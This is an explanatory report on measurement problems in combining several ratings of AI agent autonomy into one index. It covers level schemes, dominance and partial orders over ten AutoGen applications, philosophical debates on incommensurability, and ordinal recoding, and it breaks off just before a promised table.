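# Measurement problems in combining several dimensions of AI agent autonomy into one index

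## How the autonomy of AI agents is rated

The autonomy of an AI agent is the extent to which it acts without human involvement. An agent can have a lot of autonomy in one respect and little in another. For example, one agent may be able to run any code it writes but need permission for each run, while another may never ask permission but only be able to search a single database. Researchers rate agents in such respects, and some then average or multiply the ratings into one number, called a composite index. Measurement theory, which studies when numbers assigned to things carry information about those things, addresses whether such an index means anything and, if so, what it means.

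The word "agent" has no standard definition in AI. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. An OECD post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that sense their surroundings and act on them somewhat independently, using tools where a goal requires it. That description is adequate for this section. Most recent agents consist of a large language model and orchestration code, which passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line and feeds the results back. Developers settle much of an agent's autonomy in this code, for example by making the program stop and wait for a person's approval.

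People want to rate autonomy mostly to decide how closely to watch an agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, expect ratings to help with estimating risk and choosing safeguards before deployment, and with deciding who is liable when something goes wrong. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, worry that rules treating all agents alike would burden some harmless systems and leave some dangerous ones with too little oversight. Another reason is that little is known about how agents are used. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its coding agent and its programming interface, partly to find out how much autonomy people actually grant.

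Legal texts tend to treat autonomy as a scalar, a quantity with a single magnitude. The EU AI Act, for instance, refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". In *Mind the Gap*, Jego (2026) surveys eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and lists this treatment among the recurring technical inaccuracies of legal definitions.

### Levels, profiles and composite indices

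A *dimension* is one respect in which someone rates agents, such as the freedom to act without human approval. An agent's *profile* is the list of its ratings, one for each dimension. A *composite index* is a single number that a fixed rule produces from a profile. The most familiar rule is the average. A single set of levels also gives each agent one number, but the rater chooses it by picking, from a few descriptions, the one that fits the agent best. The rater therefore doesn't have to decide how much of one dimension makes up for how much of another, at least if each description covers only one dimension.

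Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays:

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan, delegate and do the work; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
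| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, nothing else |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one imaginary agent whose model, tools and task stay the same. Its task is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 2, the user has the agent read reports but does the data analysis. At level 4, the agent does the whole task and interrupts the user only to ask for log-in details or to confirm the format of the report. Because the agent's abilities are the same at both levels, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. On their account,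 an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

This keeps the definition narrow, which largely explains why one set of levels can seem sufficient. But the levels combine several things, including who makes the plan, whether the user can take control and how often the user and agent communicate, and these do not all change together. Feng and colleagues note that communication is most frequent at level 2, so it increases from level 1 to level 2 and then decreases. Rating agents by frequency of communication alone would therefore put them in a different order.

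Feng and colleagues intend the levels to be used in an "autonomy certificate". An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its technical specifications and its environment. They propose to run the agent on tasks without any help, then allow more and more user involvement until it passes a threshold of success. The amount of help it needed would determine its level. This method is somewhat at odds with their separation of autonomy from capability, because a more capable agent will generally need less help.

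The 2025 AI Agent Index, a public database of 30 prominent agents that Feng helped compile, already uses these levels. It places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 to 5. It places agents for business workflows at levels 1 to 2 while a company is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once the company has deployed them. Even a single-level rating therefore needs a note of when it applies and who is using the agent at that point.

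Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take the other course and publish profiles. Their subject is agency in general, and autonomy is one of its four dimensions. Their autonomy scale adapts the well-known levels for self-driving cars and runs from 0, where the system can act only as its principal dictates, to 5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. Efficacy is the power to affect the environment. Goal complexity concerns how far an agent can break a large aim into parts and balance them, and generality is the breadth of tasks it can handle. Each of these also runs from 0 to 5. They rate four systems:

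| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw each profile as a four-cornered figure and do not compute an overall score. They also discuss governance one dimension at a time. For instance, more autonomy calls for closer real-time supervision, while more complex goals make it harder to check whether the agent is doing what people want.

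Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep their four dimensions separate, but one of them, efficacy, is itself a small composite. It combines the size of an agent's impact (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with the kind of environment (simulated, mediated by humans, or physical). If the three steps on each scale are numbered 1 to 3, every entry in the resulting grid equals the sum of the two numbers minus one. An agent with constrained impact in the physical world gets 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, and so does one with comprehensive impact in a simulation. Agents that can only observe get 0 in every environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid initial guidance and say that the relative weighting of the environments may need adjustment.

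For an outright composite index, take the Autonomy Score of Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*. They object that existing taxonomies offer only discrete classes and depend on subjective judgement, and they want a figure that a company can track while an agent is running. So they count tasks. The initiative rate, IR, is the share of tasks that the agent generated itself. The consultation rate, CR, is the share for which it had to consult someone. The score is

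AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ fix how much each part counts. They cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose an agent handles 20 tasks, 12 of which it set itself, and consults its user on 5. Then IR is 0.6 and CR is 0.25, and with equal weights the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675. Trumpler and colleagues leave the choice of weights to the user. They suggest more weight on initiative where independent task generation matters most, and more on consultation in regulated or safety-critical settings. Collaboration, which they describe as a third way for people and agents to share a task, does not enter the score at all.

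Other composites differ in their inputs and in how they combine them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) averages up to twelve risk ratings and takes Feng and colleagues' level as a separate input. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies its inputs instead of adding them. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) has two composites, each an average over seven dimensions, and does not merge them. As early as 2005, ALFUS, a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tied the autonomy of unmanned systems to several factors.

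### Ten applications built on AutoGen

Showing what a combination rule does requires real profiles, preferably several on the same dimensions. Cihon and colleagues provide ten, for applications built on AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for assembling one or more language-model agents into a working system. They chose five of the most-starred code repositories that depend on AutoGen and five more that they judged significant. The work dates from the early period of such agents, so the ratings are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but they suit this purpose because they are public, few and complete.

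Cihon and colleagues did not run the applications. They read the source code, which is cheaper and carries no risk of an agent doing damage during the test. The price is that code inspection misses behaviour that emerges only in operation. They were after *decision autonomy*, the ability of a system to implement decisions without human oversight, and they rated it on five dimensions, which they call attributes. Actions and environment make up the "impact" of a system. Orchestration (how the agents' exchanges with one another are arranged), human-in-the-loop and observability make up its "oversight". Each dimension has a lower, a middle and a higher level of autonomy, here with the codes 1, 2 and 3:

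| Dimension | 1 (lower) | 2 (middle) | 3 (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | None, only conversation | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Runs code, so can take arbitrary actions |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Docker container, a sealed compartment that protects the host machine | Access to the internet and the local machine |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a predetermined way | Flexible interaction with a limit on its length | Interaction without a set end |
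| Human-in-the-loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

A higher observability code means less observability, because the codes measure autonomy. An application that shows its user everything it is doing gets a 1, and one whose actions nobody can see gets a 3.

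Under Feng and colleagues' definition, two of the five dimensions on Cihon and colleagues' list would fall outside autonomy, because an agent's tools would count towards agency and its environment would be a separate matter. Cihon and colleagues left out some factors they consider relevant, including how specific an agent's goals are and what it falls back on when something fails, because these depend on the underlying model or on deployment.

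Most of the ratings come from specific settings in the code. AutoGen's parameter for human input can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never", which are rated 1, 2 and 3, and a mixture of values is also rated 2. For orchestration, the raters looked for a cap on the number of rounds or automatic replies, and gave the application a 3 if the developer had set none. They also gave it a 3 on actions unless the developer had switched code execution off. An application can therefore get the top rating on either dimension because the developer left a default setting unchanged.

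Three researchers, who agreed more closely on some dimensions than on others, scored the applications and published a consensus. Cihon and colleagues print it by dimension and level, with the applications listed in each cell. Rearranged by application, it gives these profiles:

| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human-in-the-loop | Observability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
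| AutoGen Studio | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Sibyl System | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Letta | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Langflow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-Academic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Composio | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Dream Team | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| AutoTx | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| h2oGPT | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| GraphRag_Ollama | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Cihon and colleagues publish ratings by attribute and do not add them up. The closest they come to combining them is a remark that impact depends on the interplay between actions and environment, for which they give no formula. The numerical codes and the totals in the last column are this report's own, included for orientation, as are all sums, averages and products of these ratings in the sections that follow.

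The published ratings contain some inconsistencies. Cihon and colleagues write in their discussion that no system received a lower score on observability, but their table gives five systems a lower score and none the higher one. The profiles above follow the table. Cihon and colleagues also describe both Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama as applications in which one sub-agent requires a human and the rest work without one. Under the criterion for mixed settings, both should get a 2 on human-in-the-loop, but the table gives Dream Team a 3 and GraphRag_Ollama a 1. Correcting either score would change that system's total by one point.

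Platforms such as AutoGen Studio and Composio are also difficult to rate, because other people use them to build applications with varying degrees of autonomy and one profile has to represent the whole range. Even a single level can cover quite different arrangements. Cihon and colleagues compare an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools with one that needs it after each mouse click, and say that which is more autonomous might depend on the kind of action awaiting approval.

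Each of the five dimensions is coded from 1 to 3, so totals can range from 5 to 15. Nine of the ten applications total between 11 and 13. AutoGen Studio and Sibyl System have identical profiles, as do Letta and Langflow, but the four applications that total 11 all have different profiles.

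## When one agent is more autonomous than another, and when neither is

The four AutoGen applications that total 11 have different ratings that add up to the same total. For example, Composio runs code on an unprotected machine but lets its agents interact only in a fixed sequence, while AutoTx uses ready-made tools inside a container and shows its users less of what it is doing. Some agents can be compared without adding up their ratings.

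### Dominance

An agent's profile on k dimensions is x = (x₁, …, x_k). Profile x dominates profile y if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ on every dimension and xᵢ > yᵢ on at least one. If x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z, and no profile dominates itself. These two properties make dominance a partial order, called partial because it may leave some pairs unranked. Two profiles are incomparable when each is higher than the other on some dimension. Any two profiles therefore stand in exactly one of four relations: the first dominates, the second dominates, they are identical, or they are incomparable.

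Calling the dominating agent more autonomous requires only the assumption that moving up a level on one dimension never makes an agent less autonomous, whatever its other ratings. AutoGen Studio and h2oGPT have the same ratings for actions, environment and orchestration, and AutoGen Studio is rated higher on the other two dimensions. h2oGPT therefore can't rank as more autonomous, however important each dimension is relative to the others.

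Cihon and colleagues' ratings of ten applications give 45 pairs to compare. One application dominates the other in 18 pairs, the two have identical ratings in 2, and the remaining 25 pairs are incomparable.

| Application | Applications it dominates | Applications that dominate it | Number incomparable with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Studio, Sibyl System | Composio, Dream Team, h2oGPT, AutoTx, GraphRag_Ollama | None | 3 each |
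| Letta, Langflow | Composio, Dream Team, h2oGPT | None | 5 each |
| GPT-Academic | GraphRag_Ollama | None | 8 |
| AutoTx | GraphRag_Ollama | AutoGen Studio, Sibyl System | 6 |
| Composio, Dream Team, h2oGPT | None | AutoGen Studio, Sibyl System, Letta, Langflow | 5 each |
| GraphRag_Ollama | None | AutoGen Studio, Sibyl System, GPT-Academic, AutoTx | 5 |

A Hasse diagram is the usual way to draw a partial order. It has one point for each distinct profile and places a dominating profile above the ones it dominates. A line joins two points if one dominates the other and no third profile lies between them. Here the diagram has eight points and nine lines. AutoGen Studio (which shares its profile with Sibyl System), Letta (which shares its profile with Langflow) and GPT-Academic are at the top. AutoGen Studio and Letta each have lines down to Composio, Dream Team and h2oGPT. AutoGen Studio also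 has a line down to AutoTx, and both AutoTx and GPT-Academic have lines down to GraphRag_Ollama. The longest downward path has only three points, running from AutoGen Studio through AutoTx to GraphRag_Ollama. Five applications (GPT-Academic, AutoTx, Composio, Dream Team and h2oGPT) are all incomparable with one another.

Letta belongs to two incomparable pairs that are very different:

| Dimension | AutoGen Studio | Letta | GraphRag_Ollama |
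|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Environment | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Human-in-the-loop | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Observability | 2 | 1 | 2 |

AutoGen Studio and Letta differ by one level in each direction. Letta's agents can keep interacting without a set end, while AutoGen Studio caps the interaction. But Letta gives users a dashboard or explanations, while AutoGen Studio only keeps logs. It is hard to say which is more autonomous. Most people would readily call Letta more autonomous than GraphRag_Ollama, however. Letta is higher on four dimensions, by two levels on three of them, and GraphRag_Ollama is higher only because it keeps logs and has no dashboard. Dominance ignores the size and number of the differences, so it ranks neither system above the other in either pair.

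Observability causes much of the incomparability. Without it, dominance would order 32 pairs and leave only 11 incomparable. Observability is also one of the less reliable dimensions. Cihon and colleagues report agreement between their raters as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

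Among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominates both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo dominates AlphaGo. The other three of the six pairs are incomparable. For instance, Waymo rates higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

### Ties, missing facts and vague levels

Incomparable agents should not be treated as tied, even when their totals are equal, because incomparability, unlike equality, is not transitive. Dream Team and AutoTx both total 11, and Letta dominates Dream Team. If Dream Team and AutoTx were equally autonomous, Letta would have to be more autonomous than AutoTx. But Letta does not dominate AutoTx, because AutoTx is higher on observability.

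Two agents can be incomparable even when their profiles are complete. The table of profiles has no gaps, yet 25 pairs are incomparable. Better information can still change a profile and its relations to other profiles. Two of the published human-in-the-loop ratings conflict with the raters' own criterion for mixed settings, which implies a 2 for both Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama. If Dream Team's rating is changed to 2, h2oGPT dominates it. If GraphRag_Ollama's rating is changed to 2, GPT-Academic no longer dominates it. With both corrections, dominance still orders 18 pairs, but the set of pairs is different.

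A term is vague if it has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and the descriptions of levels are vague in places. For example, Cihon and colleagues found it hard to separate logs that may be useful to developers from information that makes users aware of what the system is doing. When an application is on the borderline between two levels, it can be unsettled whether it dominates another. Once the ratings are fixed, however, it is definite whether two profiles are incomparable. It may still be vague which *agent* is more autonomous overall, and some philosophers think that such cases involve only vagueness.

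### Why more dimensions leave fewer pairs ordered

Adding a dimension can turn an ordered pair into an incomparable one, but it can never make an incomparable pair ordered. To see how quickly order disappears, suppose that two agents have k ratings each, that the dimensions are independent, and that the scales are continuous, so that exact ties have probability zero. On each dimension the first agent is then higher with probability 1/2. It is higher on all k with probability (1/2)ᵏ, and the second agent has the same chance. The probability that one dominates the other is therefore

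2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 2^(1−k).

This is 1/2 for two dimensions, 1/4 for three and 1/16 for five. For twelve, the largest number of ratings that the TrustX framework averages, it is 1/2,048.

*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) derives the same formula for optimisation problems with several goals. In the paper's randomly generated test problems, less than 5% of solutions were undominated with two goals, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty.

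Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that for a large number n of random profiles with independent dimensions, dominance disappears from the whole sample at a threshold of about 2 log₂ n dimensions. Well above the threshold, almost certainly no profile dominates another. At the threshold, the number of profiles that dominate another follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. Doubling the number of agents raises the threshold by only two dimensions. It is about ten for 30 agents and about twenty for 1,000.

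Real dimensions are rarely independent. If agents that are high on one dimension tend to be high on the others, the same agent will more often be ahead on all of them. Allmendinger and colleagues note that positive correlation makes dominance more likely and negative correlation makes it less likely. The effect can be large. In *An Analysis of the 'Failed States Index' by Partial Order Methodology*, Carlsen and Brüggemann compared 177 states on the index's twelve indicators of political instability. If the indicators were independent, about 8 of the 15,576 pairs of states would be expected to be ordered, but 6,307 were. The other 9,269 pairs, well over half, were incomparable, including every pair among the nine states with the worst scores, from Somalia to Iraq.

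In the AutoGen data, dominance orders 18 of the 45 pairs of applications, whereas five independent continuous dimensions would order about 3. The main cause of the difference is that the scales have only three levels, so many applications share a level, and a tie on one dimension does not prevent dominance. Shuffling the ratings on each dimension among the ten applications breaks any link between dimensions but keeps the ties. Dominance then orders 17.5 pairs on average, almost the same as the actual 18. Without observability, the shuffled average is 22.6 and the actual number is 32. So the other four dimensions do tend to rise and fall together, but observability runs against them enough to cancel the resulting increase in ordered pairs.

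### From a partial order to a complete ranking

A composite index gives every profile a number, so it ranks every pair, including incomparable ones. If the number rises whenever any rating rises, the index also ranks each profile above those it dominates. A complete ranking that respects a partial order in this way is called a linear extension of that order.

Eight distinct profiles can be ranked in 40,320 ways (8 × 7 × … × 1), and dominance rules out all but 870. Of these, 48 agree with the plain sum, differing only in how they break its ties at 13 and 11. The other 822 fit the published ratings just as well. Two people could accept all fifty ratings and still defend different rankings, because they can disagree about how the dimensions trade off, which the ratings don't determine. The maker of an index has to decide this, usually by choosing weights.

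A weighted sum cannot produce every linear extension of the dominance order, as Carlsen and Brüggemann point out. For example, one ranking that is compatible with dominance starts with GPT-Academic, Letta and AutoGen Studio, in that order, and later puts Composio above h2oGPT. If the levels are coded 1 to 3, GPT-Academic scores higher than Letta only if observability has more than twice the weight of human-in-the-loop. Letta scores higher than AutoGen Studio only if orchestration outweighs observability, and Composio scores higher than h2oGPT only if human-in-the-loop outweighs orchestration. No set of weights meets all three conditions. Deciding to use a weighted sum therefore excludes some rankings before any weights are chosen.

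### Is one of two incomparable agents really the more autonomous?

One agent may be more autonomous than another even when neither dominates. Letta and GraphRag_Ollama give good reason to think so. Philosophers have long argued about similar cases, mostly about value, such as which of two careers is better. They often call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

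The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought incomplete rankings were usable. His approach, which goes back to *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), is to consider all the weightings that someone could reasonably defend and keep the comparisons on which they all agree. If every set of positive weights is allowed, only comparisons where one agent dominates the other remain. Allowing fewer weightings makes it possible to rank more pairs. For example, GraphRag_Ollama can have a higher weighted sum than Letta only if observability gets more than half of the total weight. Anyone who rules that out can say that Letta is more autonomous than GraphRag_Ollama without choosing exact weights or ranking Letta against AutoGen Studio.

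In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen also distinguished a best option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any other. Under dominance, none of the ten applications is the most autonomous, but five are maximal: AutoGen Studio, Sibyl System, Letta, Langflow and GPT-Academic. A supervisor who wants to focus on the most autonomous applications can watch those five most closely. Sen accepted that more thought or information may close some gaps in a ranking, while others are permanent.

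The main argument for lasting gaps is the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that does not seem right either. For autonomy, let A be Dream Team, B be AutoTx, and A+ be Dream Team moved out of its protective container and onto the local machine with internet access. The argument is then:

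1. A is neither more nor less autonomous than B.
2. A+ is more autonomous than A.
3. A+ is not more autonomous than B.
4. So A and B are not equally autonomous, and none of the three usual relations (more, less, equally) holds between them.

The conclusion follows, because if A and B were equal, anything that exceeded A would also exceed B. Dominance establishes premise 2. Premises 1 and 3 are judgements about overall autonomy, which dominance neither establishes nor contradicts. Someone who trusts the plain sum will reject premise 3, since A and B both total 11 and A+ totals 12.

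The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of resisting the argument. One is to say that there is a fact about which is greater, but people cannot find it out. Another, which it attributes to Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, is that the logic of comparative words requires at least one of any two things to match or exceed the other, whichever adjective is used to compare them. If so, this applies to "autonomous" as well as "good", and lasting gaps are impossible. Lastly, Espinoza objects in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument does not distinguish a real gap from a vague comparison. People may hesitate over premises 1 and 3 because it is indeterminate which of the usual relations holds, in which case the premises are neither true nor false.

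The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that none of the three relations holds but says the items are still comparable, because they stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls parity. For example, Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity because they are comparable, but neither was more creative and they were not equally creative. To support this, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that final sculptor. Chang argues that a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

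Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that Chang's argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Such reasoning fails for vague words, and Elson argues that "comparable" is one. Under dominance, the principle that a small difference cannot make two comparable agents incomparable is false. AutoGen Studio dominates AutoTx, but the two would become incomparable if AutoTx's developer removed the limit on how long its agents interact, which would change one dimension by one level. Chang's argument can therefore apply only to overall comparisons, not to comparisons of profiles.

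John Broome defends the opposite view in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter in a 2022 collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz. Broome first compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and those at the purple end are definitely less red. For some colours in between, it is indeterminate whether they are redder, because "redder" is vague. Broome analyses this with sharpenings, which are precise ways of drawing the line that all fit the vague word. A comparison is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. For autonomy, each defensible way of trading off the dimensions would be a sharpening of "more autonomous than". This is close to Sen's method, but the two differ on pairs on which the trade-offs disagree. On Broome's view, one of the three usual relations definitely holds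 between AutoGen Studio and Letta, but it is indeterminate which.

Broome's original case rested on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that x is more F than y, but not false that y is more F than x, then y is definitely more F than x. Elson found a counterexample in which a traveller wants to visit a large country and does not care about size beyond that. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. It is false that Ireland is better for this traveller than France, and not false that France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but that would require France to be definitely large. Broome now concedes that the principle has exceptions and relies more on gradation. As an option improves in small steps, it seems to come gradually closer to being the better one. Vagueness explains this, because the option is better on more and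 more sharpenings (ways of making "better" precise). A zone in which the option is definitely neither better, worse nor equal seems incompatible with this gradual change.

Chang replies, in the same collection, that stipulation can settle a vague case, such as whether someone is bald, but not a hard choice between careers. One can stipulate that banking is better than interior design, but the original question stays open. A set of weights in an index is also a stipulation. If Broome is right, the weights make a vague word precise, much as a legal definition does, whereas if Chang is right, they replace a real question about how the two agents compare with a different one.

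Broome's account seems to fit autonomy better. Chang restricts parity to normative comparisons, such as comparisons of justice or the strength of evidence, and accepts that length and weight allow only three relations. How far an agent acts without human involvement is a descriptive matter, more like redness than the goodness of a career. Parity becomes relevant if "more autonomous" is short for "in need of closer supervision", which is a judgement about what people should do. The general dispute is still open. Elson defends the vagueness view without the collapsing principle, while Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability and offers a model that contains both.

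### Ranking without weights

Some methods turn a partial order into a ranking without any weights. The simplest sorts profiles into levels. Carlsen and Brüggemann put all undominated objects in the top level, remove them, put the objects that are now undominated in the next level, and so on. This sorts the AutoGen applications into three levels, with AutoGen Studio, Letta and GPT-Academic (with the two duplicates) at the top, GraphRag_Ollama at the bottom, and the other four in between. But one could just as well start from the bottom and first remove the applications that dominate nothing. Then only AutoGen Studio and Sibyl System are at the top, and Letta shares the middle level with AutoTx. Another method is majority voting, which ranks one profile above another if it is higher on more dimensions, but *Beyond Arrow* (2026) notes that majorities can form cycles.

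A finer method is to average over all linear extensions. One lists every complete ranking that is compatible with dominance, notes the position of each profile in each of them, and takes the mean. Brüggemann and Patil present this as a way to get an order from the data without additional assumptions such as weights. The main obstacle is computational, because the number of linear extensions soon becomes enormous. For the 177 states, Carlsen and Brüggemann had to use an approximation. For eight profiles an exact count is easy:

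| Application | Total | Average rank (1 = highest) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Studio, Sibyl System | 13 | 1.66 |
| Letta, Langflow | 13 | 2.09 |
| GPT-Academic | 12 | 3.52 |
| AutoTx | 11 | 4.34 |
| Composio, Dream Team, h2oGPT | 11 | 5.79 each |
| GraphRag_Ollama | 7 | 7.03 |

The result agrees with the totals and breaks some of their ties. It also reflects the intuitive difference between Letta's two incomparable pairs. AutoGen Studio is above Letta in 510 of the 870 rankings, and GraphRag_Ollama in only 18.

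The average uses no weights, but it still counts every linear extension equally, as if each were equally likely to be the true ranking. Nothing in the ratings supports that assumption, and some of the 870 extensions don't correspond to any weighted sum. Equal counting also pushes objects that are comparable with few others towards the middle. In a small example from Carlsen and Brüggemann, one of four objects is incomparable with the other three, so it occupies each of the four positions equally often and its average rank is exactly in the middle. That average looks like a moderate rating, but it only reflects the absence of dominance relations between this object and the others. If there are pairs in which neither agent is more autonomous, there is no true ranking for the average to estimate.

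An agent's average rank also depends on which other agents are in the sample. AutoGen Studio ranks above Letta because it dominates AutoTx and GraphRag_Ollama, which Letta does not. Without those two applications, AutoGen Studio and Letta would tie. If we then added a hypothetical application with Letta's profile, except that it consults its user about when to stop, Letta would rank first, because Letta dominates the new application and AutoGen Studio does not.

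## What the numbers on the levels mean

The codes 1, 2 and 3 are only the most obvious numbers for the three levels that Cihon and colleagues define. Dominance depends only on the order of the levels, so it is the same for any increasing numbers, but the ranking by total can change with the numbers chosen. For example, Composio and AutoTx have equal totals with 1, 2 and 3, while other numbers can put either of them ahead.

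### Scale types and meaningful statements

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone can measure human sensation, such as the loudness of a sound. Its members debated for seven years and still disagreed, mainly about what measurement is. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped to devise the loudness scale they were arguing about, replied that there are several kinds of measurement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, counted any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule as measurement. He then classified scales by how far one may change the numerals without losing anything they represent:

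| Scale | Permitted changes | What the numbers show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one replacement | Whether two things are the same or different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any replacement that keeps the order | Also which is greater | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Also whether two differences are equal | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
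| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Also whether two ratios are equal | Length |

Each type permits fewer changes than the one above it, so its numbers carry more information.

Measurement theorists call a statement about the numbers meaningful if no permitted change to them alters whether it is true. Suppose the temperature was 0 °C on Monday, 10 °C on Tuesday and 20 °C on Wednesday, which is 32, 50 and 68 °F. The statement that the two daily rises were equal is true on both scales. The statement that Wednesday was twice as warm as Tuesday is true in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit, so its truth depends on the choice of scale. A false statement can also be meaningful in this technical sense. For example, the statement that Tuesday was warmer than Wednesday is false on both scales.

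Levels of autonomy are only ordinal unless someone shows otherwise. Their descriptions show that an agent in a Docker container has less freedom than one with access to the local machine, but not how much less, or whether the difference is as large as the one between a container and tighter limits. People who rate autonomy average such levels anyway. Anthropic, for example, averages ratings from 1 to 10, and *The Autonomous Agency Scale* averages levels from 0 to 5 while conceding that this assumes equal gaps between them.

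### Recoding three levels

Recoding means replacing the numbers on the levels with others in the same order. Composio has three higher ratings and two lower ones, while AutoTx has one higher rating and four middle ones. With the codes 1, 2 and 3, they tie at 11. With 1, 2 and 4, Composio leads by 14 to 12, and with 1, 3 and 4, AutoTx leads by 16 to 14. All three codings keep the levels in the same order, so the ratings provide no basis for choosing among them. On an ordinal scale, then, the statement "Composio and AutoTx are equally autonomous" is not meaningful if it is based on their totals.

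A little algebra shows what the comparison depends on. Let s be the step from the lower code to the middle one, and t the step from the middle code to the higher one. Composio's total is 3(s + t) above that of an application with the lower rating throughout. AutoTx's total is 4s + (s + t) above it. Composio's lead is therefore

3(s + t) − (5s + t) = 2(t − s).

Composio scores higher if the upper step is larger, and AutoTx scores higher if the lower step is larger. Coding the levels as 1, 2 and 3 makes the steps equal, so the two tie.

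The level descriptions offer some hints about which step is larger, but the hints conflict. For actions, the upper step is the move from ready-made tools to running code, and Cihon and colleagues write that code execution significantly increases the potential for impactful actions. This suggests a large upper step. For human-in-the-loop, most of the interruptions disappear between the lower and middle levels, which suggests a large lower step. Even if both guesses are right, they don't provide a common coding for all five dimensions.

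### Comparisons that survive recoding

Some comparisons of totals come out the same under every coding that the five dimensions share. For each application, let m be the number of ratings at the middle level or above, and h the number at the higher level. If the lower level has the code c, then

total = 5c + s × m + t × h.

Because the steps s and t can be any positive numbers, one application's total is at least as high as another's under every shared coding exactly when its m and h are both at least as high. An equivalent test is to sort each profile from high to low and compare the ratings place by place. Sorted, GPT-Academic's ratings are 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, and Composio's are 3, 3, 3, 1, 1. They differ only in fourth place, where GPT-Academic's is higher, so GPT-Academic has the higher total under every shared coding, even though the two profiles are incomparable. The rule also holds for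 scales with more levels, where one counts the ratings at or above each level.

The following table gives the two counts and the totals for four codings:

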